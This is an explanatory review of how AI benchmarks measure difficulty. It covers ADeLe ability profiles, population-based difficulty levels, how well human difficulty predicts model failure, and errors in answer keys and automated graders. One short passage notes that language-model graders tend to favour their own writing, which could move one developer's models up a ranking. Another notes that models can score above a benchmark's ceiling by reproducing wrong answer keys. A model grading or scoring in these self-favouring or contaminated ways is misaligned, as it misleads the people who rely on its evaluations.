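Agreement averaged 0.83 among the human raters before discussion, and 0.86 between their final ratings and GPT-4o's. Researchers usually treat 0.7 as good, but that is easy to reach when most items are in the middle of the scale. Two raters who tossed a coin between levels 2 and 3 for every item would score about 0.91. One passage of the preprint calls the 0.86 a rank correlation, which would be stronger evidence of agreement. The raters also reported that some of the hardest items were beyond their expertise, so the check is weakest on those items, where specialists would have been most useful.

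### Ability profiles

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only the items whose level on that scale is at least as high as on any other. This left 3,785 items for knowledge of natural sciences. They calculate the model's success rate at each level, fit a logistic curve, and define ability as the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 on this scale. A model's abilities on all 18 scales make up its profile.

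Adding harder items lowers a percentage score but should hardly change the profile. If each of the 699 items at level 5 had counted 500 times, Llama's score on those 3,785 items would have dropped from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Adding new models to the study doesn't change a profile either, whereas BRIDGE's difficulties and the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on which models are included.

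The profiles are less reliable for strong models because few items are at level 5 (only 19 for attention). The curve-fitting also assumes that success falls to zero by level 20, and gives this assumption half the total weight. An ability score above 5 therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

### Predicting success on new items

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether an item's levels predict if a model will solve it. For each of 15 models, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to make this prediction from the item's levels and the chance of guessing the answer.

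The predictions were measured by AUROC, the chance that the method gives a higher probability of success to a random item the model solved than to a random item it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models.

| What the predictor had not seen | ADeLe levels | Language model trained on the questions' text | Word embeddings |
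|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

(Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words' meanings.) The levels had the clearest advantage on new benchmarks, which matter most to someone deciding whether to use a model for unfamiliar work. The predicted probabilities were also close to the real success rates, differing by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

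Predictions were again weakest for the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard items. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the problem would probably be worse for them.

These results don't show that the levels mean anything in human terms. A random forest uses only the order of the levels, so it would predict just as well if someone renumbered them 0, 1, 7, 20, 50 and 90.

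### Turning a share of people into a level

Zhou and colleagues meant the levels to reflect what share of people could solve an item. Roughly, an item is at level 2 if a random group of 100 people would have a 95% chance of including someone who can solve it, and at level 3 if this takes a group of 1,000. This means about 3% of people can solve a level 2 item, since 1 − 0.97^100 is about 0.95, and about 0.3% can solve a level 3 item.

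The link between difficulty levels and the world population was a rule of thumb based on how many people reach each stage of education. It doesn't fit every scale. By this rule, only about 3 people in 10,000 would pass a level 4 item like the Sally and Anne test, but most children can pass that test by about age five.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, set out to replace the rule of thumb with estimates. Their formula is

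L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world population who would solve the item and B is the base. An item that everyone solves is at level 0, and each further level divides the share by B.

If 1% of people can solve an item, its level in base 10 is −log₁₀(0.01), or 2.0. In base 5.1, the same item's level is ln 100 / ln 5.1, or about 2.8, which falls between level 2 (one person in 26 can solve it) and level 3 (one in 133).

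Romero and colleagues also use a version that is half a level higher, L = log_B(√B/p). This puts the 1% item at 2.5 in base 10 and about 3.3 in base 5.1. The shifted version is close to the original rule of thumb, because √10 is 3.16 and the rule implies about 3 people in every 10^L. Comparing published levels requires knowing which version the researchers used, since half a level in base 10 changes the share of people by a factor of about three.

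### From test-takers to everyone

Nobody has given these items to a random sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues started with tests that particular groups had taken. They used only items that don't need a picture.

| Source | Who took it | Items used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009, a school survey | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011, maths and science tests | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 in dozens of countries | 300 |
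| ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests | Mainly young people; about 75% of the original sample lived in the US | 25 |
| UK Biobank, a health study | British adults aged 40–69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench, a test of AI reliability | 189 US and UK residents | 401 |

Romero and colleagues then asked language models to estimate the success rate for the whole world. One prompt included a PISA question about calculating a man's walking speed from his step length, a description of the pupils tested, and their success rate of 19%. The models had to estimate what percentage of all people would answer correctly in 2025, allowing for age, health, schooling and forgetting. The researchers used five models and 27 wordings of each prompt.

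The world population includes babies and people whose minds have declined with age. Romero and colleagues point out that this makes "human level" easier for an AI system to reach than if it were compared with healthy, educated adults.

### The fitted bases

For each scale, Romero and colleagues selected the items that had their highest level on that scale, including ties. They averaged the items' estimated difficulty for the world population at each level and fitted a straight line through the averages. A steeper line gives a larger base.

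| Scale | Base | Fall in the share of people who succeed, from level 1 to level 5 | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 10 | 10,000-fold | |
| Volume | 32 | About 1,000,000-fold | 0.65 |
| Attention | 17 | About 87,000-fold | 0.86 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 670-fold | 0.77 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | About 9-fold | 0.57 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | About 7-fold | 0.43 |

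If these bases are even roughly right, a level means very different things on different scales, so a model with an ability of 4 on two scales isn't equally far ahead of people on both. But there is good reason to doubt the bases, because each line runs through at most five points and averaging hides how much the items at each level vary. For understanding other minds, the line sloped the wrong way, as if people found higher-level items easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to the small number of items at levels 3 and 4.

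The tests also cover a narrow range of difficulty. A volume level of 5 means at least 16 hours of work, but the UK Biobank test gave people two minutes for all 13 questions, and school tests don't contain 16-hour questions. The base for volume can therefore only describe the lower levels. The low base for reasoning may have a similar cause. Test makers usually leave out questions that almost nobody can answer, so the success rates of easy and hard items are closer than they would be on a wider range of problems.

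The base also gives only the rate at which the share of people who would solve an item falls as its level rises. Under the formula, everyone succeeds at level 0 on every scale, but the fitted lines have different intercepts, from −0.55 to 2.55. An item's level and the base are therefore not enough to reliably work out what share of people would solve it.

### Testing the extrapolation

Since the true world success rates are unknown, Romero and colleagues tested the language models on a smaller extrapolation whose answer was known. They gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as the younger participants or one country's pupils, and asked for the rate in the whole sample. As a baseline, they used the subgroup's unadjusted rate.

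| | ICAR: correlation | ICAR: average error | TIMSS: correlation | TIMSS: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted subgroup rates | 0.948 | 6.8 points | 0.83 | 12.9 points |
| Language model with the smallest error | 0.976 | 3.0 points | 0.71 | 12.1 points |
| Range for all five models | 0.922–0.976 | 3.0–4.3 points | 0.53–0.71 | 12.1–16.4 points |

The adjustment helped on ICAR. All five models had a lower average error than the baseline, and the best, GPT-5 Chat, more than halved it, although two of the five had lower correlations.

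On TIMSS, the unadjusted subgroup rates ordered the items better than any of the language models did. The two best models had slightly smaller average errors than this baseline, so they got the overall level about right but ordered the items poorly. The comparison is approximate, because the baseline figures are averages over subgroups and each model's correlation covers all its predictions together, but the gap in correlation is large.

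Romero and colleagues found that the TIMSS results varied by country. The correlation was about 0.59 for a group that included the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, and about 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia. They argue that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows, rather than at random. That may be true, but it's a problem for a world estimate because the five countries named in the first group have only about 5% of the world's people.

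Even the ICAR success only weakly supports the full extrapolation. Each subgroup was part of the whole sample, so the models were partly predicting results for people whose data they had already been given. Extrapolating from ICAR's mostly young, mostly American test-takers to everyone alive is a much larger step, and there is no known answer to check it against.

The language models' estimates for the world population also differ. On TIMSS, DeepSeek's estimates differed from the pupils' success rates by 9 percentage points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. If 60% of pupils solve a question and both adjustments are downwards, DeepSeek's typical adjustment would give a world rate of 51%, or level 0.3 in base 10, and the others' would give about 16%, or level 0.8. Romero and colleagues treat the smaller gaps as better calibration, but a small gap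 shows only that an estimate is close to the pupils' success rate, and the true world rate could be further from it.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab reused the data from this project but judged extrapolation to the whole population "too fragile for now". In *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, it instead compared models with 13- and 14-year-olds, using pupils' observed results on 183 TIMSS questions. To represent a pupil at about the top 20% mark, the Lab imagined one who solves every question that at least 20% of pupils solved and fails all the others. This is a simplification, because real pupils miss some easy questions and solve some hard ones. Language models overtook this imagined pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on every group of scales where a comparison was possible.

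### Items that almost nobody solves

Current models can easily match good pupils, so the items of most interest are now the ones that challenge specialists. A general sample is almost useless for measuring how hard those items are. If none of ReliabilityBench's 189 participants solves an item, the true success rate for people like them could be anything from zero to about 1.6%, which in base 10 means any level from about 1.8 up. Researchers would have to test about 300,000 random people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success on a level 5 item, which one person in 100,000 can solve.

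When the data contain no successes on an item, a language model asked to extrapolate has to rely on its own estimate of how many people could solve it. Small errors in percentage points also become large errors in difficulty level. If the true rate is 0.01% and the model estimates 0.1%, the error is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the item moves a full level in base 10. An average error of 3 percentage points, as on ICAR, can therefore be far too large to place expert-level items, even if it looks excellent.

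Testing specialists would give a firmer starting point. Suppose one person in 20,000 has the right training, 65% of them solve an item, and nobody else can. Then about one person in 31,000 worldwide can solve it, which puts the item at level 4.5 in base 10. Researchers can measure the 65% and look for evidence on the number of specialists, but they also need to check the assumption that nobody else would succeed.

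But a level calculated in this way mostly reflects how many people have studied the subject. Roughly one person in 20,000 speaks Icelandic, so a question written in Icelandic that any Icelandic child could answer would be at about level 4.3. A physics problem that takes a specialist a week could have the same level. For someone deciding whether a model can do a specialist's work, specialists' success rate and solving time are more useful than the share of humanity who could answer the question.

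## How well human difficulty predicts model failure

Specialists' success rates and solving times can help predict a model's results only if models tend to fail on the items that people find hard. Human difficulty may predict results well across tests of different levels but not within a single test. For example, a model might solve 97% of primary school maths problems, 60% of problems from school competitions and 20% of problems from a university competition, but have the same 20% success rate on the easiest and hardest university problems. It would also fail 3% of the problems that a ten-year-old can do, while solving some that defeat most students.

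Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, because competitions leave good records of how people did.

### Across a whole benchmark

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, each with a human-assigned level from 1 to 5. Qu and colleagues estimated each problem's difficulty for AI from the results of 140 language models, without using the levels, and then compared these estimates with the levels. The median estimated difficulty rose with the human level overall and in most subjects, with exceptions such as level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. The estimates also varied more at higher levels, so a label of 5 predicts a single problem's difficulty for AI less precisely than a label of 1 does.

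Qu and colleagues plot difficulty as the log odds that a model with an ability of 0 fails the item. Ranking items by the ability a model needs for an even chance of passing can give a different order. Suppose item A has a slope of 0.5 and log odds of failure of 1, and item B has a slope of 2 and log odds of failure of 2. A model with an ability of 0 has a 27% chance of passing A and a 12% chance of passing B. But a model needs an ability of 2 for an even chance on A and only 1 on B. Some of the exceptions could therefore depend on the choice of measure.

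In *How Hard is Math?*, Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o mini, on 1,000 problems drawn at random from each of two competition benchmarks, HARP and Omni-MATH. Both benchmarks take their difficulty levels from a scale that Art of Problem Solving, a maths education company, uses to compare competitions. Whether a model got a problem right accounted for 13.5% of the variation in difficulty level on HARP and 4.7% on Omni-MATH, equivalent to correlations of about 0.37 and 0.22.

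A single right or wrong answer is hard to predict, so these correlations can be low even if difficulty strongly affects average success. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of problems at six levels, and a model's success rate falls in even steps from 90% at level 1 to 40% at level 6. The correlation between level and individual answers would be only 0.36. The HARP result is therefore compatible with human difficulty predicting a model's average success at each level well, even though it poorly predicts whether the model will solve a particular problem.

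Marking errors probably lowered the correlations too. The language model that marked the answers agrees with human graders only 86% of the time.

### Within a narrow band

Helzerman and colleagues also gave the six models 360 problems from the Putnam, a difficult competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. All are at levels 7, 8 or 9. Competitors' scores tracked the levels closely, with a correlation of 0.80, but the models' success rates were about the same at all three levels. The models' answer length and confidence each correlated with level at below 0.10.

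Correlations usually shrink when the items cover a smaller range of difficulty, but the competitors faced the same range. Their scores are less noisy because they average many people's attempts, while each model made only one attempt per problem, and less noisy scores tend to correlate better with other measures. But noise alone wouldn't explain why the models' success rates were flat.

Another possibility is that these models were too weak for the Putnam. None of the six was a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). If a model can solve only the few problems whose answers are easy to guess, it may do equally badly at every difficulty level. A current model's accuracy might fall as the problems get harder, or it might solve nearly everything and do equally well at every level.

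The finding matters because many benchmarks for current models contain only items that are hard for specialists. Even if human ratings separate these items from school problems, they may not help much in predicting which of the hard items a model will fail.

### Predicting the human level from the text

A benchmark builder could train a program to predict human difficulty levels instead of paying experts to assign them. Helzerman and colleagues tried this by training ModernBERT, a small language model, on problems paired with human-written solutions. They used 200 problems from each of levels 1 to 6 in each benchmark and held out a tenth for testing.

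| Tested on | Average error after training on the same benchmark | Average error after training on the other benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.82 levels | 1.07 levels |
| Omni-MATH | 0.60 levels | 0.86 levels |

On the other benchmark, the program's average error was below the 1.5 it would get by always answering "level 3", so some of what it learned carried over. But its error was about a quarter of a level higher than on the benchmark it was trained on, and the share of exactly right predictions fell from 42–57% to 29–37%. Both benchmarks use the same scale, so the program had probably learned partly to recognise the style of particular competitions.

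It did worse in the narrow band. After training on other Omni-MATH problems at levels 7 to 9, it put 31% of the Putnam test problems at the right level, and guessing among three levels would get 33%. (There were only 36 problems in that test.)

### What models represent and what they fail

A model might contain information about how hard humans find a problem without failing more often on the problems humans find harder. As a model processes a problem, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum matches a known quantity as closely as possible on training examples, then test the probe on new ones.

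Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict a problem's difficulty before the model started its answer. On problems from the AMC, a family of American school competitions, difficulty was based on students' results, and the best probe reached a rank correlation of 0.88. On GSM8K's grade-school word problems, difficulty was based on language models' results, and the best probe reached only 0.58. They conclude that models encode human difficulty better than model difficulty.

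The comparison is confounded because the two kinds of difficulty were measured on different problems. GSM8K covers a much narrower range of difficulty than the AMC, so its problems would be harder to rank whatever the source of the difficulty ratings. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) fixed this by using the same AMC problems for both. It also measured each model's own success rate instead of relying on other models' results. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, has three settings for how long it reasons before answering.

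| Rank correlation with | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, from activations | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, from the problem's words alone | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| The model's own success rate, from activations | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The original finding holds up on the same problems. But word counts alone, weighted toward rarer words, predict human difficulty at 0.72 to 0.74, so much of what the probes pick up may be topic and vocabulary. For example, a problem that mentions logarithms is probably harder for schoolchildren than one about apples.

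The success rates are also harder to predict because Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated them roughly, from only five attempts by GPT-OSS-20B at each problem. As the model reasons for longer and solves more problems, more of the rates are probably 100%, so fewer problems can be ranked by success rate.

Even so, the probe for the model's own success predicted its failures better than human difficulty did at all three settings. As the model reasoned for longer, the correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty also fell, from about 0.65 to about 0.45. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that human labels may increasingly misdescribe what is hard for models. GPT-OSS-20B is far weaker than the best current models, so the gap may be wider for them, but these results don't show whether it is.

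Human difficulty still predicted how much the model wrote. GPT-OSS-20B produced longer reasoning on problems that students found hard, even when it could reliably solve them. Helzerman and colleagues similarly found that on HARP, the length of a model's answer tracked the human difficulty level slightly better than correctness did. A human difficulty scale may therefore still help estimate the cost of running a model on problems it no longer fails.

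### What "ten times longer" means

METR's time horizons and BRIDGE both assume a straight-line relationship between difficulty for AI and the logarithm of human time. The curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks instead has a nearly flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes. Their equation is

log odds of success = ability − slope × f(log₂ human time)

where f converts human time into difficulty for AI. If f is a straight line, this is the usual logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, which can be steep in some places and flat in others. They required only that it never fall as time increases, and used the same curve for all 26 systems. A second version uses item response theory and lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, with related tasks tending to differ in the same direction.

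A more flexible curve always fits the data it was fitted to at least as well as a straight line, so a fair comparison requires new tasks. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups. They predicted the results for each group using curves fitted to the other four. Both versions of the flexible curve beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the differences for individual AI systems were too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for a bend depends on combining all the systems.

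Outside the flat stretch, the fitted curve is close to a straight line. This shape affects what it means to call one task "ten times longer" than another. Suppose an AI system solves half of all 30-minute tasks, each doubling of human time normally halves its odds of success, and the flat stretch is completely flat.

| Human time | Success rate with a straight line | Success rate with a flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes |
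|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 91% | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 5 hours | 9% | 9% |

Lengthening tasks from 3 to 30 minutes doesn't change this system's success rate, but lengthening them from 30 minutes to 5 hours cuts it from 50% to 9%. Its 50% horizon isn't well defined, because it solves half the tasks at every length from 2 to 30 minutes. The real curve rises a little over that range, so each system does have a horizon, but a small change in ability can change that horizon a lot.

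The bend most affects systems from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems in the data, the straight and curved versions gave nearly the same predictions. The bend is therefore a better reason to doubt the size of some past jumps than to doubt recent horizons of several hours.

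It is unclear why the curve is flat there. The cause may be which tasks METR happened to include at those lengths, in which case the curve for another set of software tasks could be flat somewhere else or have no flat stretch.

Human time also doesn't account for much of what decides success on a particular task, as GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours showed. When an AI system attempted the same task several times, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would have been about 60% if the chance of success depended only on the system's ability and the task's human time.

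### Items that people find easy

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on items far below a model's ability. If ability exceeds difficulty by 5, the predicted success rate is 99.3%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of such items that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. Most people can answer its 544 questions without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

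The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and over several tries they got at least one answer right in every family. But when a family counted as solved only if the model was consistently right across all variants and repeated runs, these five solved 85.8% of families on average (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies the top scorer as GPT-6.2 Astra. The least consistent of the 18 models solved almost every family at least once but only 18.6% consistently.

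Some of this drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model with an independent 97% chance on each question will get four in a row right only 89% of the time, and so will a person with the same error rate. Showing that models are less consistent than people requires a human figure scored by the same rule. Even if people are no more consistent, the low figure matters to someone who wants to automate a task, because a process that runs thousands of times will hit the failures.

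The benchmark also doesn't measure how often models fail on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models get wrong. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, made a mistake in four attempts. This filter isn't very strict, since even if all five models had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly, there would be a 46% chance of at least one mistake in the 20 attempts. But it removes the many easy questions that models never get wrong, so models probably fail less often on everyday questions than on the benchmark.

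The failures clustered around visual perception, which was involved in 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time also helped much less on visual tasks than on text and symbols. A single scale of human difficulty would rate both counting mugs and adding small numbers as very easy, although one is much harder for models than the other.

Failures like these also distort the logistic curve. A model that gets 97% of trivial items right will appear to be only about 3.5 points above them in ability, because that is where the curve reaches 97%. If it also solves olympiad problems, no single ability fits both results. Testing specialists sometimes deal with careless mistakes by adding a ceiling:

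P = c / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

With c at 0.97, a model 5 points above an item has a 96.3% chance on it, and even the easiest item can't raise that chance above 97%. This limit keeps the slips from lowering the estimate of the model's ability on hard items. Measuring c still requires testing the model on easy items, and c may differ between text and images.

### Where a human scale can be used

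Human difficulty ratings best predict average model failure across groups of items that differ widely in difficulty. A developer can use them to check that a benchmark runs from school problems to research problems, or to check whether a new model has improved mainly on the harder ones. Even rough ratings are good enough for this if there are enough items at each level.

Human difficulty is a poor guide for deciding which tasks to hand over to a model. Neither good exam results nor the ease of a task is good evidence that the model will get it right every time. An employer who wants a model to copy figures from photographed receipts should therefore test the copying itself, several times on each receipt and with different layouts.

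Misjudging whether a model can do a hard task is riskier in safety testing. If specialists need a week for a step in making a dangerous pathogen, that doesn't show that a model will fail at it. Similarly, the difficulty levels of the Putnam problems didn't show which ones the six models would fail. Testers should run the model on the step, or on a safe substitute that demands the same skills, before they treat the step as a barrier.

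For a new benchmark, the easiest check is to plot several models' success rates against human difficulty, separately for each subject. Nguyen and Fithian recommend looking at whether the curve falls at all and whether it falls equally fast everywhere. If success drops steadily as human difficulty rises, the human scale is a reasonable summary for those models and those items. Where the curve is flat, differences in human difficulty shouldn't count as differences in what the models can do. The check needs repeating as models improve, since a clear slope may later flatten almost completely.

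## Expert checks of answer keys and automated graders

Comparing human difficulty with model failures assumes that the failures are real. An item with a wrong reference answer looks extremely hard because even the best models seem to fail it. A grader that passes poor work makes items look easier than they are. Specialists can find both kinds of error, but they have to work out the answer or judge the response themselves, which usually takes longer than rating an item's difficulty.

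### How GPQA's builders validated their questions

Ordinary proofreaders couldn't check the answers to GPQA's specialised questions, so its creators paid specialists to attempt each other's questions. One specialist wrote a question, and a second in the same field tried to answer it. The writer could then revise the question before a third specialist tried it. Three people from other fields also attempted each question, to test whether the answer was hard to look up.

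Writing and checking each question took roughly two hours of paid time: 30 minutes for the writing, 15 for each specialist's check and 20 for each outsider's. The specialists earned almost $100 an hour on average, and the dataset cost about $120,000.

Across all the questions collected, the specialists' answers matched the key 65% of the time. The other 35% could reflect faulty questions or specialists' mistakes. When the builders read the comments on these mismatches, they found that in a quarter of cases the specialist had admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the match rate to about 74% (65 + 35/4) and leaves 26% in doubt. The true share of faulty questions is probably lower, since some of the other specialists may not have noticed their mistakes or may not have known the answer.

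GPQA Diamond, the subset that developers usually report, should have far fewer answer-key errors than the full set. It includes a question only if both specialists got it right, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. This filter works less well if the specialists share the writer's misconceptions.

Suppose 15% of the original questions had a wrong key, and specialists matched wrong keys 10% of the time and correct keys 75% of the time. Their overall match rate would be the observed 65%. Both specialists would match the key on 56% of the questions with correct keys and 1% of those with wrong keys, so about 0.3% of the questions that passed would have a wrong key. But if specialists made the same mistake as the writer on half of the questions with wrong keys (and matched correct keys 68% of the time, to keep the overall rate at 65%), about 9% of the questions that passed would have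 a wrong key.

A question can also contain a mistake and still have a usable answer key. One GPQA physics question refers to the "Kraus operators" of a quantum state, although these belong to processes that change states, and one of its formulas has a wrong coefficient. The first specialist to check the question answered it incorrectly, blamed their own carelessness, and said they liked the question. The second pointed out the bad wording, but it stayed because the builders had allowed only one round of revision. A physicist who read the question later could still tell which option was meant to be right.

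### What wrong keys do to a score

If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that solves every item scores 95%. More generally, if a model never reproduces the wrong answers and solves the items with wrong keys as often as the others, its score is 0.95 times the share of items it solves.

| Share really solved | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with 5% wrong keys | 47.5% | 76% | 89.3% | 93.1% | 95% |

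Strong models lose the most points to wrong keys, which also make the differences between them look smaller. A model that solves 94% of the items makes three times as many mistakes as one that solves 98%, but appears to make only about 1.5 times as many (10.7% against 6.9%). On multiple-choice items, weak models lose even less than the table suggests, because a wrong guess sometimes matches the wrong key.

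A model that scores well above 95% on this benchmark must be matching some of the wrong answers in the key. Its training data may have included the key, or the model may have learned to predict the mistakes that question writers make. An estimate of how many of the key's answers are wrong shows the score above which gains stop being evidence that a model is better at science.

Wrong answer keys often leave the ranking of models unchanged, but not always. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of benchmarks in which AI systems turn plain-language questions into database queries. Correcting the questions and reference queries changed how the methods ranked. The paper's own audit covers benchmarks in which the right decision follows from a written policy. It found errors shared by the process that generated the reference answers and the process that checked them by replaying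 them. Replaying can't catch shared errors, so whoever checks a key needs to derive the answer by a separate route.

### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from about 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. According to *A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the top questions. Expert reviewers saw only the submissions that leading AI models got wrong.

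This filter makes the benchmark harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes those, leaving 190 sound questions. Nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys also get through, because the models will almost never match a wrong key, so their share rises from 5% to about 21%. If the models could solve 95% of the sound questions, it would rise to about 51%, so reviewers see a larger share of wrong keys as models improve.

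Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) didn't have to fully verify a question's reasoning if doing so would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for science, published an audit estimating that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong (cited in *HLE-Verified*, 2026). The answer key for one disputed question gives oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, which decayed almost at once, and chemists doubt that it would be a gas or behave like a noble gas.

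The organisers then ran their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Neither figure is an exact error rate, because a published paper that contradicts an answer may itself be wrong, and an expert who disagrees with a key may be mistaken, as GPQA's specialists often were. But if even 18% of the keys in those subjects are wrong, a perfect model would score about 82% on them. Wrong keys matter much more for models that get most of the sound questions right than they did for GPT-4o, which scored 2.7% on the whole exam.

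*HLE-Verified* sorts the questions into three groups: those that passed verification unchanged, those that could be repaired, and those that remain in dispute until someone with the right knowledge can settle them. Testers can then report scores without the disputed questions. In physics, Ansari and colleagues concluded from their specialists' re-grading that leading benchmarks are nearly saturated, which the uncorrected scores had hidden.

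Errors are easier to catch while the question writers are still available. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop where contributors submitted questions that at most three of five AI models could answer. Contributors also had to write out a full solution, which neither the models nor the other contributors saw at that stage. This requirement was meant only to make them think through the derivation, and in several cases doing so exposed a mistake and led them to correct the answer.

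Three checks followed. Contributors reviewed each other's questions, the solutions and the models' answers, and found some major errors. A language model then checked every question for typos, gaps and faulty reasoning. Finally, the authors rechecked any question that no model had solved, which is where a difficulty filter concentrates errors. A second specialist would probably have caught more, since authors can easily repeat their own mistakes.

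Problems like these seem to be common. Epoch AI reviewed a batch of eight benchmarks, verified one, judged three to be flawed and couldn't reach a verdict on the other four because too little information was available (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### When the model is right and the key is wrong

In TheoPhysEval, the set of 50 unpublished physics calculations, a program marks only the final answers. Chandra and colleagues contrast this with First Proof, a similar mathematics challenge in which people assess whole proofs. The program first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors that the model had avoided. Each item is worth two percentage points, so if three such errors had stayed in the answer key, GPT-6 Astra would have scored 92% instead of 98%, and readers might have attributed the difference to the model's limits.

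These specialists were working on problems close to their own recent papers, so their answer keys should have been about as reliable as possible. But it is easy to drop a factor of two in a long calculation, and nobody else had checked these unpublished results.

When a model's answer doesn't match the answer key, the key is more likely to be wrong if the model is strong. Suppose again that 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong. If a model solves half of all items, about one mismatch in ten involves a wrong key. If it solves 95%, about half of them do. The items a strong model "fails" are therefore the best ones for specialists to check, and there are few enough to check thoroughly.

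Checking only the failures introduces a bias, however, because it can raise the model's score but never lower it. A model whose wrong answer matches an error in the key still gets credit. This is a small problem in TheoPhysEval, where a model is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number as the key by accident. It is a bigger problem for multiple-choice questions and for graders that often accept bad answers. Testers can avoid it by also having specialists check a random sample of the answers that the program marked right.

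### Ranking answers and scoring them

Researchers can compare a language model's grading with experts' in two ways, by checking whether it ranks the answers in the same order or whether it gives them the same marks.

The grader in *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores AI models on chemical and biological safety, using two scales out of 100. The defence score reflects how well a model keeps to its safety rules when a user repeatedly presses it to break them. The harm score reflects how usable any dangerous answers it gives are. Three specialists marked a sample of the same material, including 90 cases for defence.

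| | Defence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the three experts (ICC) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Rank correlation between grader and experts | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Grader's average score compared with the experts' | 23.8 points higher | 18.4 points higher |

The grader's defence scores were too high when the models refused, and its harm scores were too high when they complied. The first error made the models look safer and the second made them look more dangerous, so the errors don't show a general bias towards caution.

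A rank correlation can't reveal that an automated grader scores every answer too high by the same amount, but this error can change decisions. Suppose experts give five answers 20, 35, 50, 60 and 70 points for harm, and the grader gives each of them 18 points more. A regulator that acts on any answer above 65 would act on one answer using the experts' scores and three using the grader's (68, 78 and 88).

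Subtracting the average gap from the grader's scores may not fix this. If experts score an answer at 90 on a scale that stops at 100, the grader can overrate it by at most 10 points, so the gap has to be larger for other answers. Jin and colleagues use the grader only to rank models, not to measure how dangerous they are.

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.78 means that the grader and the experts put about 79% of pairs in the same order, and 0.63 means about 72%. Averaging the grader's scores over many answers per model reduces the effect of random errors, but not of errors that favour particular models. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research which found that language models tend to favour their own writing when they grade. This bias could move one developer's models up the ranking.

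Adding more automated graders does not replace experts either. Jin and colleagues compared graders from five model families, whose scores agreed closely on defence but much less on harm. They point out that agreement among language models is not the same as agreement with people. Five graders trained on similar text could all give high scores to the same confidently written but useless protocol.

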